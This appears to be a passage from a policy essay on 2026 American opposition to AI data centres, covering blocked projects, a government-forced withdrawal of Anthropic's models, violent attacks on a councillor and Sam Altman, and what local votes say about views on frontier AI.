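Nobody seems to have measured whether blocking American projects reduced total computing power or only moved it elsewhere. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment was still rising in September 2026. That suggests the effect has been small so far, though investment might have risen faster without the opposition.

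Whether blocking sites reduces the number of data centers built depends largely on what developers are short of. Suppose they have 100 sites ready but can get enough chips, turbines and transformers for only 70. If towns block 25 sites, developers can still fill 70 of the remaining 75, and the total doesn't change. If states block 45, only 55 are left, and the total falls by about a fifth.

The equipment shortages that Axios described suggest that the United States was closer to the first case in early 2026. If so, most local victories moved computers elsewhere without reducing their number. If the new governors restrict anything like 45% of planned capacity, the country could reach the second case. Developers could still build abroad, but they would lose time because a large site takes more than a year to build.

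Even then, frontier models might be the last thing affected, because a company short of computing power can limit its free services and keep its next training run on schedule. Texas could be an exception because some of its sites are so large. One of them, Nexus Hubbard, is a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic. If Hinojosa's moratorium stopped it, a campaign about water and electricity bills would have directly delayed a frontier developer. But construction has already begun, and moratoriums usually exempt projects that are under way.

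### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Trump administration has done more to take frontier AI off the market than any opponent of AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its new model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This happened soon after Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release. The order called the arrangement voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. That seems right, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably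 treat a government request as mandatory.

Export controls restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, and nobody designed them to restrain AI. But they worked within a day, while the kill-switch bill was still waiting for a vote in December. Congress is partly debating whether to create a power the president already uses.

People who fear dangerous models might welcome the precedent, but it only stopped customers from using the models and didn't stop Anthropic from training the next ones. It also left the decision to officials who didn't have to explain themselves, which would hardly satisfy someone whose main objection is that a few unaccountable people control AI. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

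### Attacks on officials and executives

A few opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Days later an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Neither attack injured anyone.

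Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that researchers of extremism partly blame the way people promote AI, because they think talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, since someone who believes nothing can stop AI has little reason to write to a councillor. But it can't be the whole explanation, because millions of people hear the same talk and harm nobody. Warnings of extinction could also push an unstable person towards violence, which is a reason to word them carefully but doesn't affect whether they are true.

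Evidence about the political effect comes mostly from other movements. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s helped the movement's allies, while violent protests pushed white voters towards candidates who promised law and order. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in a campaign against modern technology but didn't slow its development.

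The attacks of 2026 don't seem to have hurt or helped the campaign against data centres. It won nearly everywhere seven months later, but opposition was already growing quickly before April. Town councillors, unlike executives, usually can't hire guards, so the most likely effect of more attacks is that fewer people will want to serve on councils.

### Votes about data centres and votes about AI

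Casar called the revolt against data centres "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". There is some support for this in the exit poll, where 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial influence on how they voted for Congress. A few months earlier, only 6% had named AI as one of their top two issues in The Argument's poll. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and voters didn't have to rank them against concerns such as the price of groceries. Ruddock, who is sympathetic to the opponents, points out that voters were also thinking about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement.

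The reasons people give are mostly local. Data Center Watch's earlier summary lists electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space. A town might vote against a warehouse or a chemical plant for the same reasons. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that people are also angry about the power of technology companies, which has more to do with AI. But that complaint is about the companies that own the data centers, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could share it.

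Voters in Piqua, for example, could reject a data centre and the officials who supported it, but they had no way to vote on whether Meta should train a more capable model somewhere else. The votes are therefore very good evidence that Americans want a veto over what gets built near them, but only weak evidence that they want frontier AI to slow down.

Many of them probably want that too. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. But a politician could please the voters of Piqua without setting any guardrails. A law on electricity costs, water and secrecy, like the one Landsman is planning, could answer most of their stated complaints without affecting any AI models.
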